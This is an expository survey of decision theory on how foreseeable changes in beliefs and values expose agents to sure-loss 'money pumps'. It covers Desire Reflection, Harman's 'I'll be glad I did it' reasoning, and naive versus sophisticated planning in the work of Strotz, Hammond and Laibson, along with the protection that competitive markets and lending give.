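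When other things are not equal, it can be sensible even to choose a change in belief that leaves one exploitable. In Maher's example, an agent thinks that Persi, a persuasive magician, has a 90 per cent chance of knowing how a coin will land. If she talks to him, she will become certain of whatever he tells her. She now thinks that certainty would be too confident, and a bookie could exploit the difference. But with $1 to win and $2 to lose, betting on his word has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, whereas not talking to him is worth nothing. If she cannot learn what he knows without being fully persuaded by him, she should talk to him.

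The bookie doesn't need to know any of this. His profit depends on how likely the change is and on the gap between the confidence she will have and the confidence she now thinks the circumstances would justify. She may be to blame if she orders the ten drinks herself and not if someone spikes her lemonade, but the bookie can exploit this kind of foreseen change either way, and every figure in the table is the same. The arithmetic is also the same whether the change is in what she believes or, as with the opera ticket, in what she wants.

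## Whether present values must match expected future values

Reflection asks a person to keep her present confidence equal to the confidence she expects to have later. A foreseeable change of taste can cost an agent money in the same way as a foreseeable change of belief, so it is natural to look for a similar rule about desires. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes one, which he calls *Desire Reflection*. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable a person finds X now, and Des₂(X) how desirable she will find it at some later time. Let E₁ be her present expectation, the same kind of weighted average that Reflection uses. The principle is:

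Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

A person who satisfies the principle that present values must match expected future values cannot foresee that she will regret what she now decides. She can still foresee a change in her tastes, such as liking bananas better today and oranges better tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

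The formula assumes that desirability can be compared across times, which may not be possible. Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. If the numbers represent only a person's preferences at one moment, there may be no fact about whether Monday's 10 equals Tuesday's 10. Arntzenius takes no side on this and requires only that some permissible choice of scales makes the equation true for every pair of times. Someone who will want everything twice as intensely next year can pass this test, because a change of unit removes the difference. But changing the zero or unit never reverses the order of two numbers, so a person fails the test if she is certain that her preference between two things will reverse.

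### Changes that average out and changes that don't

The principle that present values must match expected future values holds when a person's desires change only because she learns something, provided that her own choice is not evidence about what she will learn. Suppose a jazz ticket is worth £80 to her if a certain trumpeter is playing and £40 if he is ill. She thinks these are equally likely, so the ticket is worth £60 to her now. When she finds out tomorrow, its value to her will rise or fall by £20, so the expected change is zero.

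A seller who charges £5 for each swap can't exploit this, because the first swap is a good bet even though it might go badly. She swaps to jazz today. If the trumpeter is ill, she swaps back tomorrow and ends up like a pumped agent, with her opera ticket and £10 less. But if he is playing, she has given up £5 and a £50 ticket for an £80 one, so she gains £25.

In Arntzenius's example of a violation, a customer has a regular order of orange juice at a drinks stand. Today she thinks it worth 10 cents to have coffee instead on the day after tomorrow. She knows that tomorrow she will think it worth 10 cents to switch that day's order back to juice, though she will have learned nothing in between. The merchant can charge her 10 cents for each change. The 20 cents she loses equals the difference between coffee's advantage over juice today (+10 cents) and its advantage tomorrow (−10 cents).

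The merchant can exploit her even if her taste has only a 50 per cent chance of reversing. Coffee's expected advantage tomorrow is then zero, 10 cents below its advantage today. The merchant can turn this gap into a sure loss by adding a side bet, much as Lewis's bookie did with the farmer's third ticket. He sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if her taste reverses.

| | Taste reverses | Taste stays the same |
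|---|---|---|
| Change the order to coffee | −10 | −10 |
| Side bet | +10 | −10 |
| Change the order back to juice | −10 | – |
| Extra value of the drink she ends up with | 0 | +10 |
| Total, compared with refusing everything | −10 | −10 |

She has no objection to any of these trades at the time, and the merchant could make her want them by taking a fraction of a cent off each price. If the chance of a reversal is *q*, he charges 20*q* cents for the same ticket, and she loses 20*q* cents whether or not the reversal happens. That loss is again the gap between the present and the expected future figure. If she were indifferent today and equally likely to move towards coffee or juice, there would be no gap, and the merchant would have nothing to sell her today. So this kind of pump works only if tastes change in a predictable direction.

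Arntzenius admits that the customer could foresee the second trade and refuse the first. He still finds the foreseen switch "deeply worrying" and compares it to circular preferences. The comparison seems weak, since the customer's preferences are consistently ordered on both days.

### Mary's boxes and Mary's lottery

Arntzenius's main argument relies only on *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids violations that arise merely from learning. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your utilities and your original beliefs. The friend learns something he may not tell you, but he may advise you. You should surely take his advice, and a future self who differs from you only in knowing more is in the same position as the friend.

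He uses the weak principle against *evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by how good the news of having done them would be. Mary can take box A alone, or boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, expected her to take only A, and is empty otherwise. On this theory, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so she types "A" into a computer. Before anyone acts on her instruction, she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If A is empty, having chosen both is worth $1 and having chosen A alone is worth nothing. If A contains $10, having chosen both is worth $11 and having chosen A alone is worth $10. Whatever she sees, she will wish she had chosen both, and she knew this before she typed.

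In *causal decision theory*, an act's value depends only on what it causes. The money is already in box A or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets Mary $1 more either way. She would therefore choose both from the start, and seeing the contents would not change her mind.

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz replies that the predictor is irrelevant. Suppose Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, she still has a one in 10,000 chance of winning it through an administrative error. She should obviously buy. Later, when she has forgotten whether she did, she learns whether she won. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket because, given that result, she is $1 better off if she didn't. Schwarz concludes that a rational person can do something while certain that she will later hope she didn't.

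He keeps a different version of the principle, which says that *given* that a person will later desire X to some degree, she should desire it to that degree now. Mary satisfies this. If she doesn't buy a ticket and will later value not having bought one at $1,000, then she has won without paying, which is worth $1,000 to her now. The averaged version fails because the probabilities depend on the act. If Mary is about to buy a ticket, she expects to win half the time, so she expects the value she later places on not buying to average about $500. But if she didn't buy, she would almost never win, so not buying is worth only 10 cents to her now.

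A causal decision theorist could answer that if Mary learns she has won, she should be glad she bought a ticket, because buying it very probably won her the money. Her hope is the opposite because hope depends on the value of news. The blog post *Regrets?* (2009) uses this distinction against Arntzenius. Hoping in this way violates Desire Reflection, but there is nothing wrong with it. Defenders of the principle therefore have to explain why the desires that guide action must satisfy it when hopes need not. The appeal to a better-informed future self can't explain this, because it sounds just as convincing as advice about what to hope for. *Regrets?* finds no other explanation. Until someone provides one, Desire Reflection is a doubtful reason for preferring causal to evidential decision theory.

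### One correct set of values

Learning causes no trouble for Desire Reflection in ordinary cases like the trumpeter's, so it would help if changes in values were themselves a kind of learning. Pettigrew examines a view of this sort, which he calls the *One True Utility Solution*. It holds that there is one correct utility function, and that a person's values at any time reflect her opinions about what it is. The utility she gives an outcome *s* is her expectation of its correct utility:

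U(*s*) = Σ P(V is the correct utility function) × V(*s*)

On this view, someone who gives up playing in a band to study physics has changed her mind about which life is better. Reflection, applied to opinions about the correct utilities, then takes the place of Desire Reflection. Pettigrew proves that if a person satisfies Reflection in this form and treats which utilities are correct as independent of the other facts, the value she now gives an act equals the value she expects to give it later.

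His example is Effie, who is 20 and is considering joining the army. She thinks the correct utility of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, while civilian life is worth 5 in either case. Enlisting is therefore worth 5 to her, and she is indifferent. She knows that by 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other, whatever she does. Enlisting will then be worth either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average is 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present values or her expected future ones.

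Fernando's pension scheme is a harder case because he knows how his opinion will change. Reflection implies that he should already think it better to leave the money to his children than to give it to charity. But nobody should defer to an opinion that a drug such as LSQ will give them, so Pettigrew considers a *Weak Reflection Principle*, on which people should defer only to future opinions that are rational and rationally formed. If Fernando's later opinion is merely a prejudice of age, he can ignore it and sign up for the scheme.

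Fernando's partner Franklin is a counterexample even to the weak principle. He now ranks health charities above educational ones, and he expects to reverse the ranking by the time he retires. He thinks both rankings and the gradual move between them are reasonable. Pettigrew gives a parallel case about belief. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash justifies any confidence between 44 and 47 per cent, and an analyst drifts from 45 to 46 per cent over two hours without learning anything. She seems perfectly rational, and she could have foreseen the drift without having any reason to start at 46.

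A person's future opinion may still be evidence, but how much it should change her present opinion depends on how reliable it is. In a case that Pettigrew takes from Titelbaum and Kopec, ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. A member who has reached a verdict should be 90 per cent confident in it. If she then asks another member at random and he disagrees, she should drop to 50 per cent, because she is as likely to be the one who is wrong as he is. If he agrees, she should be certain. In neither case does she adopt his confidence in her verdict, which is 10 per cent if he disagrees and 90 per cent if he agrees. Defenders of the one-correct-utility view can therefore tell Franklin to take account of what he will think later, and then to act on his present opinion.

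That advice would not protect Franklin from a seller. If his scheme charged a small fee to move his donation from schools to hospitals now, and another to move it back when he retired, he would pay both. A predictable drift in values can be exploited even if all values are opinions about a single truth and every opinion along the way is reasonable.

Pettigrew's main objection to the view is that it requires too many facts about value. He accepts some, such as that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on his finger. But the view also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by how much, since otherwise there is no single correct utility function. He finds this extremely implausible. His own weighted average of past, present and future values does not assume that any of them is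 closer to the truth than the others.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use their future attitudes as a guide without any theory about correct utilities. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. By being glad, she means preferring what one did to the alternative, which need not involve feeling happy. She spells out the reasoning as follows:

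1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
2. If a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be in a worse position to know or to judge, she should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The first premise already rules out easy counterexamples, such as a drug that makes people glad to have taken it. Harman rejects the second premise, which she calls *Reflection for Desires*.

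Her clearest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, and this preference will be entirely reasonable. But it doesn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning would equally support waiting. Weakening the conclusion to say that either choice is reasonable doesn't help, because having a baby now would still be a mistake, and one she can recognise.

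According to Harman, the second premise looks plausible because the corresponding claim about beliefs does. Beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same, so a better-informed later belief has authority over an earlier one. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves, and that changes. The mother's preference is reasonable because of an attachment that the fourteen-year-old does not yet have. When Harman chose to work, by contrast, working was better for reasons that did not depend on any new attachment. Those reasons explained both why she should work and why she would be glad, so her future gladness was good evidence about what to do.

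A simpler diagnosis is that a choice can't be justified by gladness that the choice itself creates. This fits the fourteen-year-old's case, but Harman doubts that it explains every case. There may be acts that a person ought to do but would reasonably regret doing and be glad to have avoided. "I'll be glad I refrained" would then be a bad argument for refraining, even though the person would prefer to have refrained whichever way they chose. Harman leaves open whether any such acts exist.

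Harman still treats future gladness as a reason to think that one should do something, but other facts can defeat that reason, such as the gladness coming from an attachment or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She applies this to someone who expects that joining the army reserves would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and that he would then value those traits. His gladness is no reason to join, and the same would apply to Aneri and the police. Nor should people choose whatever would make them gladdest. A mother who is only just coping with four children would be intensely glad to have had a fifth and only mildly glad to have stopped at four, but she should stop at four.

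Pettigrew is harsher and thinks the reasoning always goes wrong, because it ignores what the person wants now and uses her later values to compare what she did with what she might have done. He thinks she should compare the outcomes by how much she would value each one if she chose it. In his example, a diner chooses between two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes her hate both, though chocolate slightly less. She will prefer chocolate to lemon whichever menu she orders, but she should obviously order the first, where she will love her dessert.

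If making a choice causes an agent to be glad she made it, that gladness gives her some protection against a money pump, as Aneri's adaptive values do. For example, a mother who is glad she had her baby would pay nothing to undo the choice.

### Values that recommend their own replacement

None of this explains when a person has good reason to acquire a new value. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) proposes that a value gives someone reasons only while she holds it. He is answering Thomas Nagel's objection that such a theory lets people work towards things they know they will later have reason to undo, as if their future selves were less real.

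According to MacIntosh, a person deciding whether to change a value should ask whether continuing to hold it makes the thing she values more likely. Usually it does, because people try to get what they want, and then she should keep the value. If holding it makes no difference, she may keep it or drop it. For example, someone who loves collecting peaches is free to take up philosophy once peaches are extinct. Sometimes holding a value makes the thing valued less likely, and then she should replace it.

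MacIntosh's main example is a prisoner who cares only about shortening his sentence. Other people will help him, but only if he comes to care about keeping agreements. His present value therefore gives him a reason to adopt a different one. The new value may later lead him to keep an agreement when breaking it would have got him out sooner. MacIntosh sees no conflict, because the prisoner acts on the old value until the change and on the new one afterwards. Keeping the agreement isn't a sure loss either, provided he could not have had the help without the change.

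Under the test, the agent with the opera and jazz tickets should skip the listening session because its present values give it no reason to acquire the reversed ones. The sophisticated planner reaches the same conclusion.

Some changes in a person's values happen whether or not she has reason to make them. MacIntosh thinks that she should then treat her future values as a force of nature, which she has to plan around but need not obey. Suppose someone most wants a demanding career, which she values at 10, and values a less demanding one at 7 and temporary jobs at 0. She foresees a strong desire for children, which would leave her a 40 per cent chance of keeping up the first career and a 90 per cent chance of keeping up the second. The second has an expected value of 6.3 and the first 4, so she should train for the second. She considers her later desires only because they affect what she will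 do. The customer at the drinks stand can reason in the same way and keep her order unchanged.

MacIntosh is less sure what someone should do after such a change. In the main argument, he holds that she should act on her new value, but in a note he leaves open whether she should instead act on the last value she held rationally. On the second view, a customer who had already paid for coffee should drink it even after coming to prefer juice, and the merchant would collect only one fee.

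## Naive and sophisticated planning

MacIntosh's advice to treat one's future values as a force of nature helps only people who foresee the change in their values. Since the 1950s, economists have called such people sophisticated and compared them with naive people, who expect to keep wanting what they want now. The two may have the same values at every moment and differ only in what they predict. In the simplest examples, this difference is enough to make the naive person exploitable and the sophisticated person not.

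### Why plans come undone

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period and makes the plan that is best by her present values. He concluded that she usually would not keep to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happened.

The trouble comes from one way of discounting the future. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason has the same force all year. But she may also care more about the date as it gets closer, and closeness changes every day. In a day-by-day version of Strotz's model, the value she gives a plan on day τ is

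Φ(τ) = Σ λ(*t* − τ) × *u*(*c*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is what she consumes on day *t*, *u* is the utility of consuming it, and λ is the weight she gives to a day that far from the present. As τ advances, every weight shifts.

Strotz proved that she will always confirm her earlier plan only if λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ, meaning each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Economists call this exponential discounting. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, day 2 counts twice as much as day 3 on both day 1 and day 2. With weights of 1, ½ and ½, she weights days 2 and 3 equally on day 1, but gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3 once day 2 arrives.

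Many people seem to discount in the second way. Someone might take $1 today over $2 tomorrow, yet prefer $2 in 26 days to $1 in 25. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, considers such reversals the most compelling experimental evidence that utility functions change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers another trivial treat.

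The saver's ranking of the same two outcomes reverses although she has learned nothing new, and a seller needs only this reversal to exploit her. We can therefore call it a change in values, even though she follows one rule throughout, which is to favour the present. The change is not endogenous, because it happens as time passes, whatever she does.

### The two procedures

Whenever a naive planner has to choose, she finds the best complete plan still open to her, judged by her current values, and carries out the first part of it. At the next choice she plans again, using whatever values she has then. Strotz called such people spendthrifts.

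A sophisticated planner reasons backward from her last choice. For each situation in which she might make that choice, she works out what she would do, given the values she would have then. She does the same for the choice before it, taking into account what would follow, and continues until she reaches the present. Strotz described this as finding the best plan among those that a person will actually follow.

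Strotz also discussed *precommitment*, which means removing one's own later options or attaching a penalty to them. Ulysses precommitted by having his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this lost him interest he could have used. Only a planner who foresees the change has a reason to precommit, because a naive planner thinks she will stick to the plan anyway.

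Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, set out both procedures for deciding when to stop doing something. One of their examples is a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow. Suppose that quitting causes 12 units of discomfort on the day she quits, and that each day's delay does 5 units of harm to her health in later life. She counts today's discomfort in full and everything later at half. Her weighted total of discomfort and harm is therefore 12 if she quits today, 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 if she quits tomorrow, 11 if she quits in two days, and 13.5 if she quits in three. On the tenth day, her doctor will make her quit if she hasn't already.

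If she is naive, she plans on each of the first nine days to quit tomorrow, so she quits on day 10. If she is sophisticated, she reasons backward from day 10. On days 9 and 8 she would wait for day 10, since she weighs a delay of one or two days at less than 12. On day 7 she would have to wait three days, so she would quit. On days 6 and 5 she would wait for day 7, and on day 4 she would quit. By the same reasoning, waiting on day 1 would mean waiting until day 4, so she quits on day 1. The naive smoker goes through the same discomfort and does herself 45 units of extra harm, though no one has tried to exploit her.

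Working backwards requires a last choice to start from. When time is continuous or has no end, researchers disagree about what a sophisticated planner would do. Jin and Yang propose a definition that covers those cases, but it sometimes differs from the classical one.

Strotz mistakenly thought that the sophisticated planner would behave like an exponential discounter whose constant discount rate matched her current one. As Shefrin recounts, Robert Pollak gave a counterexample in 1968. What the planner should consume today depends on everything her later selves will do, and therefore on how she discounts the whole future.

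### Hammond's potential addict

In 1976 Peter Hammond extended the problem beyond consumption plans with the example of a man who is thinking of trying an addictive drug. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets out the example as a decision tree. The man would most like to take the drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is to abstain, and his last is to become an addict. But if he tries the drug, he will become addicted and then prefer continuing to stopping.

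A naive agent plans to try the drug and then stop. He tries it, reconsiders, and carries on, which was the result he least wanted. A sophisticated agent first considers the later choice and sees that he would carry on. He therefore rules out trying and stopping, and abstains because he prefers that to addiction. A resolute agent would try the drug and then stop as planned, against his new preference.

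The addict's own act changes what he wants, whereas Strotz's consumer will favour day 2 when it comes, whatever she does on day 1. Hammond thought the distinction inessential, because in both cases preferences reverse and someone who anticipated the reversal might have chosen differently. He was right about the two procedures, since neither refers to the cause of the change. But because the causes differ, the potential addict, like Aneri, can avoid the change if he foresees it, while Strotz's consumer, like Fernando, can only prepare for it.

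Hammond's story is not quite a case of sure loss. Once the man has tried the drug, never having started is no longer an option, and Hammond does not specify how the man's new values would rank it. If they would rank addiction higher, he has done badly only by his old values.

The man's loss becomes certain if he can stop only by booking a place at a clinic in advance, for a non-refundable £100. If he is naive, he books the place, tries the drug and never goes to the clinic. He ends up addicted and £100 poorer, which is worse by both sets of values than being addicted without having paid, provided he still cares about money. A seller who understands naive planners can profit by charging them for parts of plans that they will not carry out.

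### Two offers to a naive agent

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the seller does so with no drug and no change in the goods. An agent lives for three days and has logarithmic utility, which means that consuming *c* units gives her ln *c*, so each doubling of her consumption adds the same amount. She gives full weight to the current day and half weight to each later one:

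- on day 1 she values a plan at ln *c*₁ + ½ ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃
- on day 2 she values what remains at ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃
- on day 3 she values what remains at ln *c*₃

The agent starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Because she is naive, she believes on day 1 that she will still give days 2 and 3 equal weight on day 2. She can trade only with a monopolist, who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers.

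On day 1 she values her endowment at ln 3 + ½ ln 2, or about 1.445. The monopolist looks for the bundle with the smallest total that she values equally. Since day 1 counts twice as much as each of the other days, that bundle has the form (2*x*, *x*, *x*), which she values at ln 2 + 2 ln *x*. Setting this equal to ln 3 + ½ ln 2 gives *x*² = 3/√2, so *x* is about 1.456. He offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). She is indifferent between this bundle and her endowment, and would prefer the bundle if he added slightly more.

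She consumes her 2.91 units, and day 2 begins. Day 2 now counts twice as much as day 3, so the bundle with the smallest total that she will accept has the form (2*y*, *y*). Her holding of *x* units for each day is worth 1.5 ln *x*, and the new bundle is worth ln 2 + 1.5 ln *y*. These are equal when *y* = *x* ÷ 2^(2/3), or about 0.918. He offers her 1.84 units for day 2 and 0.92 for day 3, and she accepts again.

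| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

She ends up with less on every day than if she had refused both offers, so she is worse off by any values that favor more consumption. The first trade moved goods from day 2 to day 3, the second moved most of them back, and she paid for both. The agent with the opera ticket also paid for two swaps, but its values reversed because it chose to attend the listening session. Here, nothing the agent does causes the reversal.

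### Why the sophisticated agent refuses

An agent with the same utility functions and correct predictions would turn down the first offer. She can see that accepting it would lead to the last row of the table, which by her day 1 values is worth 1.33, compared with 1.445 for her endowment.

Laibson shows that the monopolist has no better first offer. The agent knows that after any trades on day 2 she will hold twice as much for day 2 as for day 3, so she judges an offer by the final bundle it will lead to, which has the form (*c*₁, 2*x*, *x*). She will accept only if ln *c*₁ + ½ ln 2*x* + ½ ln *x* is at least ln 3 + ½ ln 2, which simplifies to *c*₁ × *x* ≥ 3. The bundle costs the monopolist *c*₁ + 3*x*. Since *c*₁ and 3*x* are positive and their product is at least 9, their sum is at least 6. The cheapest bundle she will accept is therefore her endowment.

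He also cannot profit by waiting until day 2, as Skyrms's bookie did with the farmer, because she will then hold 2 units and 1 unit, exactly the proportions she will want. In some other examples, even a sophisticated agent loses.

If there were no monopolist and she could move goods between days one for one, her consumption wouldn't show whether she was naive. A naive agent with 6 units would plan to consume (3, 1.5, 1.5), but after consuming 3 on day 1 she would change her mind and split the rest into 2 and 1. A sophisticated agent would foresee that split and still consume 3 on day 1. With logarithmic utility, the way she later divides her savings changes the value of saving by a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect how much she wants to save. Pollak discovered this coincidence. Two people can therefore consume the same amounts for years even though a stranger with the right offers could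 ruin only one of them.

Naive and sophisticated agents do behave differently under utility functions other than the logarithmic one. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study utility of the form *c*^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ = 1 is the logarithmic case and a higher θ means a person is less willing to move consumption from one time to another. They prove that the sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one if θ is above 1 and less if θ is below 1, however the two discount the future.

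With 6 units and Laibson's weights, the naive agent consumes 2.49 on day 1 and the sophisticated agent 2.46 if θ = 2. If θ = ½, they consume 4.00 and 4.14. The sophisticated agent knows that her day 2 self will leave too little for day 3. If she strongly dislikes uneven consumption, she saves more to compensate. Otherwise, she consumes more on day 1 because her day 2 self will partly waste what she saves. Teaching people about their own inconsistency will therefore not reliably make them save more. The rule also fails when future wages are uncertain or people cannot borrow freely.

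### Degrees of naivety

Most people probably know something about how they will change, but not enough. In the usual model of partial naivety, an agent is sure that she will be more patient than she will be, but she overestimates her patience less than a fully naive agent does. For example, when day 2 comes, Laibson's agent will give day 3 half the weight of day 2. If she is fully naive, she expects to weight the two days equally. If she is partially naive, she might expect to give day 3 two-thirds of the weight of day 2.

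The monopolist can offer her (2.94, 1.77, 1.18), which she values as highly as her endowment and expects to keep. On day 2 he offers her 1.94 and 0.97 in exchange for what she has left, and she accepts. She again ends up with less on every day, but she loses 0.14 units in total instead of 0.33. The loss approaches zero as her prediction approaches the truth, but any overestimate between the two extremes still produces a sure loss.

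Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model partial naivety differently. Their agent thinks his patience varies at random from one period to the next, and he may overestimate the chance of being patient. He is fully naive in the limiting case where he is certain he will be patient but never is. At the other extreme, his beliefs are correct.

Chatterjee and Garrett's model helps to explain how naivety could survive experience. In the usual models, a fully naive agent keeps finding that she has preferences she had thought impossible, and it is hard to see why she never notices. Chatterjee and Garrett's agent can attribute each impatient day to bad luck. He also has one consistent set of preferences, which already takes account of changes in his patience, so his mistake is a false belief about himself.

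Real people may not fit anywhere on this scale. Shefrin argues that the evidence favours a model of two mental systems in conflict, one fast and impulsive and the other slow and deliberate, over a model in which a person calmly works out the moves of her future selves. If he is right, people who know they will give in to temptation may still not plan as the backward procedure requires.

### What competition prevents

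Laibson imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save his life and would therefore pay $10 million for one. His mistake costs him nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If he believed that only one farm's apples would save him, and the farmer knew it, the farmer could charge him everything he had.

Laibson and Yariv's theorem rules out self-impoverishing trades in competitive equilibrium for agents whose preferences change. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and choices at which every market clears and all agents do what they think is best for themselves, given their beliefs. The theorem holds even if those beliefs are wrong, but it requires time-separable preferences and, in the 2004 version, free trading.

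In the three-day example, suppose a unit of consumption on any day trades for a unit on any other day. On day 1 the naive agent swaps half a unit of day 2 consumption for half a unit on day 3, which gives her (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2 she swaps it back and returns to (3, 2, 1). Each trade gives her goods worth as much as those she hands over, so her holdings are always worth 6 units. She therefore cannot end up with less on every day, because that bundle would be worth less than 6 units.

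She could still lose if goods for day 3 were predictably more expensive on day 1 than on day 2, since she buys them on day 1 and sells them on day 2. But other traders could then profit by selling them on day 1 and buying them back on day 2, and their competition would remove the price difference. Competition would also undercut the monopolist's first offer, since a rival could offer her (3, 1.49, 1.49) and still make a profit.

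This protection has limits even where the theorem holds. Laibson shows that competitive trading can make all of an agent's selves worse off without reducing her total consumption. He also argues that competing firms have little reason to educate naive customers, using a model of bank accounts with fees that some customers fail to foresee. Suppose an account costs £100 to run, half the customers are naive and will pay £60 in these fees, and the rest avoid them with £10 worth of effort. Competition pushes the price down to £70. Naive customers pay £130 in total, and the others bear a cost of £80, including their effort. A rival with no hidden fees would have to charge £100. If it explained the fees to naive customers, they would learn to avoid them and keep their existing accounts, which would then cost them only £80.

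The theorem covers Strotz's and Laibson's consumers, whose values change as time passes, but not Hammond's potential addict, because his first dose changes what he gets from later ones.

The families of preferences that Selden and Wei found to be safe in markets include some changes of both kinds. They call a plan *effectively consistent* if the naive and sophisticated procedures lead to the same consumption at every set of prices and every level of wealth, and if someone with a single, unchanging utility function would choose it too. One condition that guarantees this is that the utility functions for the first two periods have the form

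U₁ = *f*₁(*g*(*c*₁)*c*₂, *g*(*c*₁)*c*₃) and U₂ = *f*₂(*g*(*c*₁)*c*₂, *g*(*c*₁)*c*₃)

The functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ can differ, which is how tastes change, but *g* must be the same in both. First-period consumption then scales up the benefit of consumption in both later periods by the same factor. The amount the consumer spends in the first period therefore does not depend on how she will divide the rest, so a wrong prediction about the division does not distort it. Since U₂ depends on *c*₁, the condition allows some endogenous change. A separate condition covers quasilinear utility, which increases in direct proportion to the amount of one good.

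Laibson's agent meets the first condition, with *g*(*c*₁) = *c*₁. At any market prices she consumes as if she had the unchanging utility function ln *c*₁ + ⅔ ln *c*₂ + ⅓ ln *c*₃. Yet the monopolist exploits her. Someone who really had that utility function would refuse his first offer, because she would value it at 1.45 and the endowment at 1.56. Selden and Wei's guarantee applies to a consumer who buys as much as she likes at given prices. A seller who makes an all-or-nothing offer can charge her for the future she wrongly expects, so it matters again whether she is naive.

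### Competing lenders

A loan falls between these two settings, because lenders compete for the borrower but she is bound to one of them once she signs. Chatterjee and Garrett start from Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi's 2010 model of lending to borrowers who overweight the present. In that model, competing lenders offer good terms for early repayment. Borrowers sign expecting to repay early, then repay late and pay a penalty. Judged by the values they would have without the bias, they borrow too much and repay too late.

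Chatterjee and Garrett derive similar contracts for their agent with random patience. In the simplest version, he thinks he may be patient or impatient in each period, while the lenders know he will always be impatient. They offer him a choice between consuming much later on good terms and consuming sooner on worse ones, and he always consumes sooner. Competition leaves the lenders with no profit, so the present value of his consumption equals that of his income. Unlike Laibson's agent, he therefore cannot end up with less in every period than his income would have given him.

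They also find that impatient borrowers get worse terms even when everyone's beliefs are correct. A penalty for spending early therefore does not by itself show that a lender is profiting from a borrower's naivety. When beliefs are correct, a regulator cannot make the borrower better off if it must let lenders break even and, like them, cannot observe the borrower's patience.

Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that naive borrowers consume too early, while Chatterjee and Garrett conclude that they often consume too late, because the contracts are designed for more patience than they have. The conclusions differ in large part because Heidhues and Kőszegi judge the outcome by the values of a long-run self without the bias, and Chatterjee and Garrett judge it by the borrower's actual impatience in each period.

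## Losses that foresight does not prevent

Once Laibson's three-day consumer could predict her own choices, she could escape the monopolist just by refusing his offers. But refusing does not always help, because a sophisticated planner may have to pay money to prevent something it foresees its later self doing.

### Paying to have an offer withdrawn

Suppose the agent starts the morning with a jazz ticket. It values jazz at £60 and opera at £40, and by evening these values will have reversed, whatever it does. A seller announces that in the evening he will swap jazz tickets for opera tickets at £10 each. The agent knows it will accept, because the opera ticket will then be worth £20 more to it than the jazz ticket. By its morning values, the swap will leave it with a £40 ticket and £10 less in cash, a net value of £30 compared with the £60 it would have had by keeping the jazz ticket.

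The seller now offers to cancel the evening swap for £15, payable at once. Having a jazz ticket and £15 less is worth £45 to the agent, so it pays.

| Course of action | By the morning values | By the evening values |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers and keep jazz | £60 | £40 |
| Pay £15 to cancel the swap | £45 | £25 |
| Pay nothing now and swap in the evening | £30 | £50 |

By both sets of values, paying leaves the agent £15 worse off than refusing both offers. It has suffered a sure loss even though it predicted every step correctly.

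The seller could have charged up to £30 for the cancellation, or almost £40 if he had also raised the evening fee to just under £20, the most the agent would then accept. He could take at most the same £40 from an agent with the same tastes that never looked ahead, so foresight has not reduced the amount at risk. Foresight would have helped if the change had come from an optional listening session, because the agent could have stayed at home.

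Whether this is exploitation depends on who created the evening swap. If the seller invented it in order to charge for cancelling it, the agent would have been better off had the seller never turned up, and the £15 is more like protection money than a price. But suppose the theatre always exchanges tickets for £10, and a neighbour charges £15 to lock the jazz ticket in a safe until the show. The figures are the same, but the neighbour has improved the agent's position from £30 to £45 by the agent's morning values.

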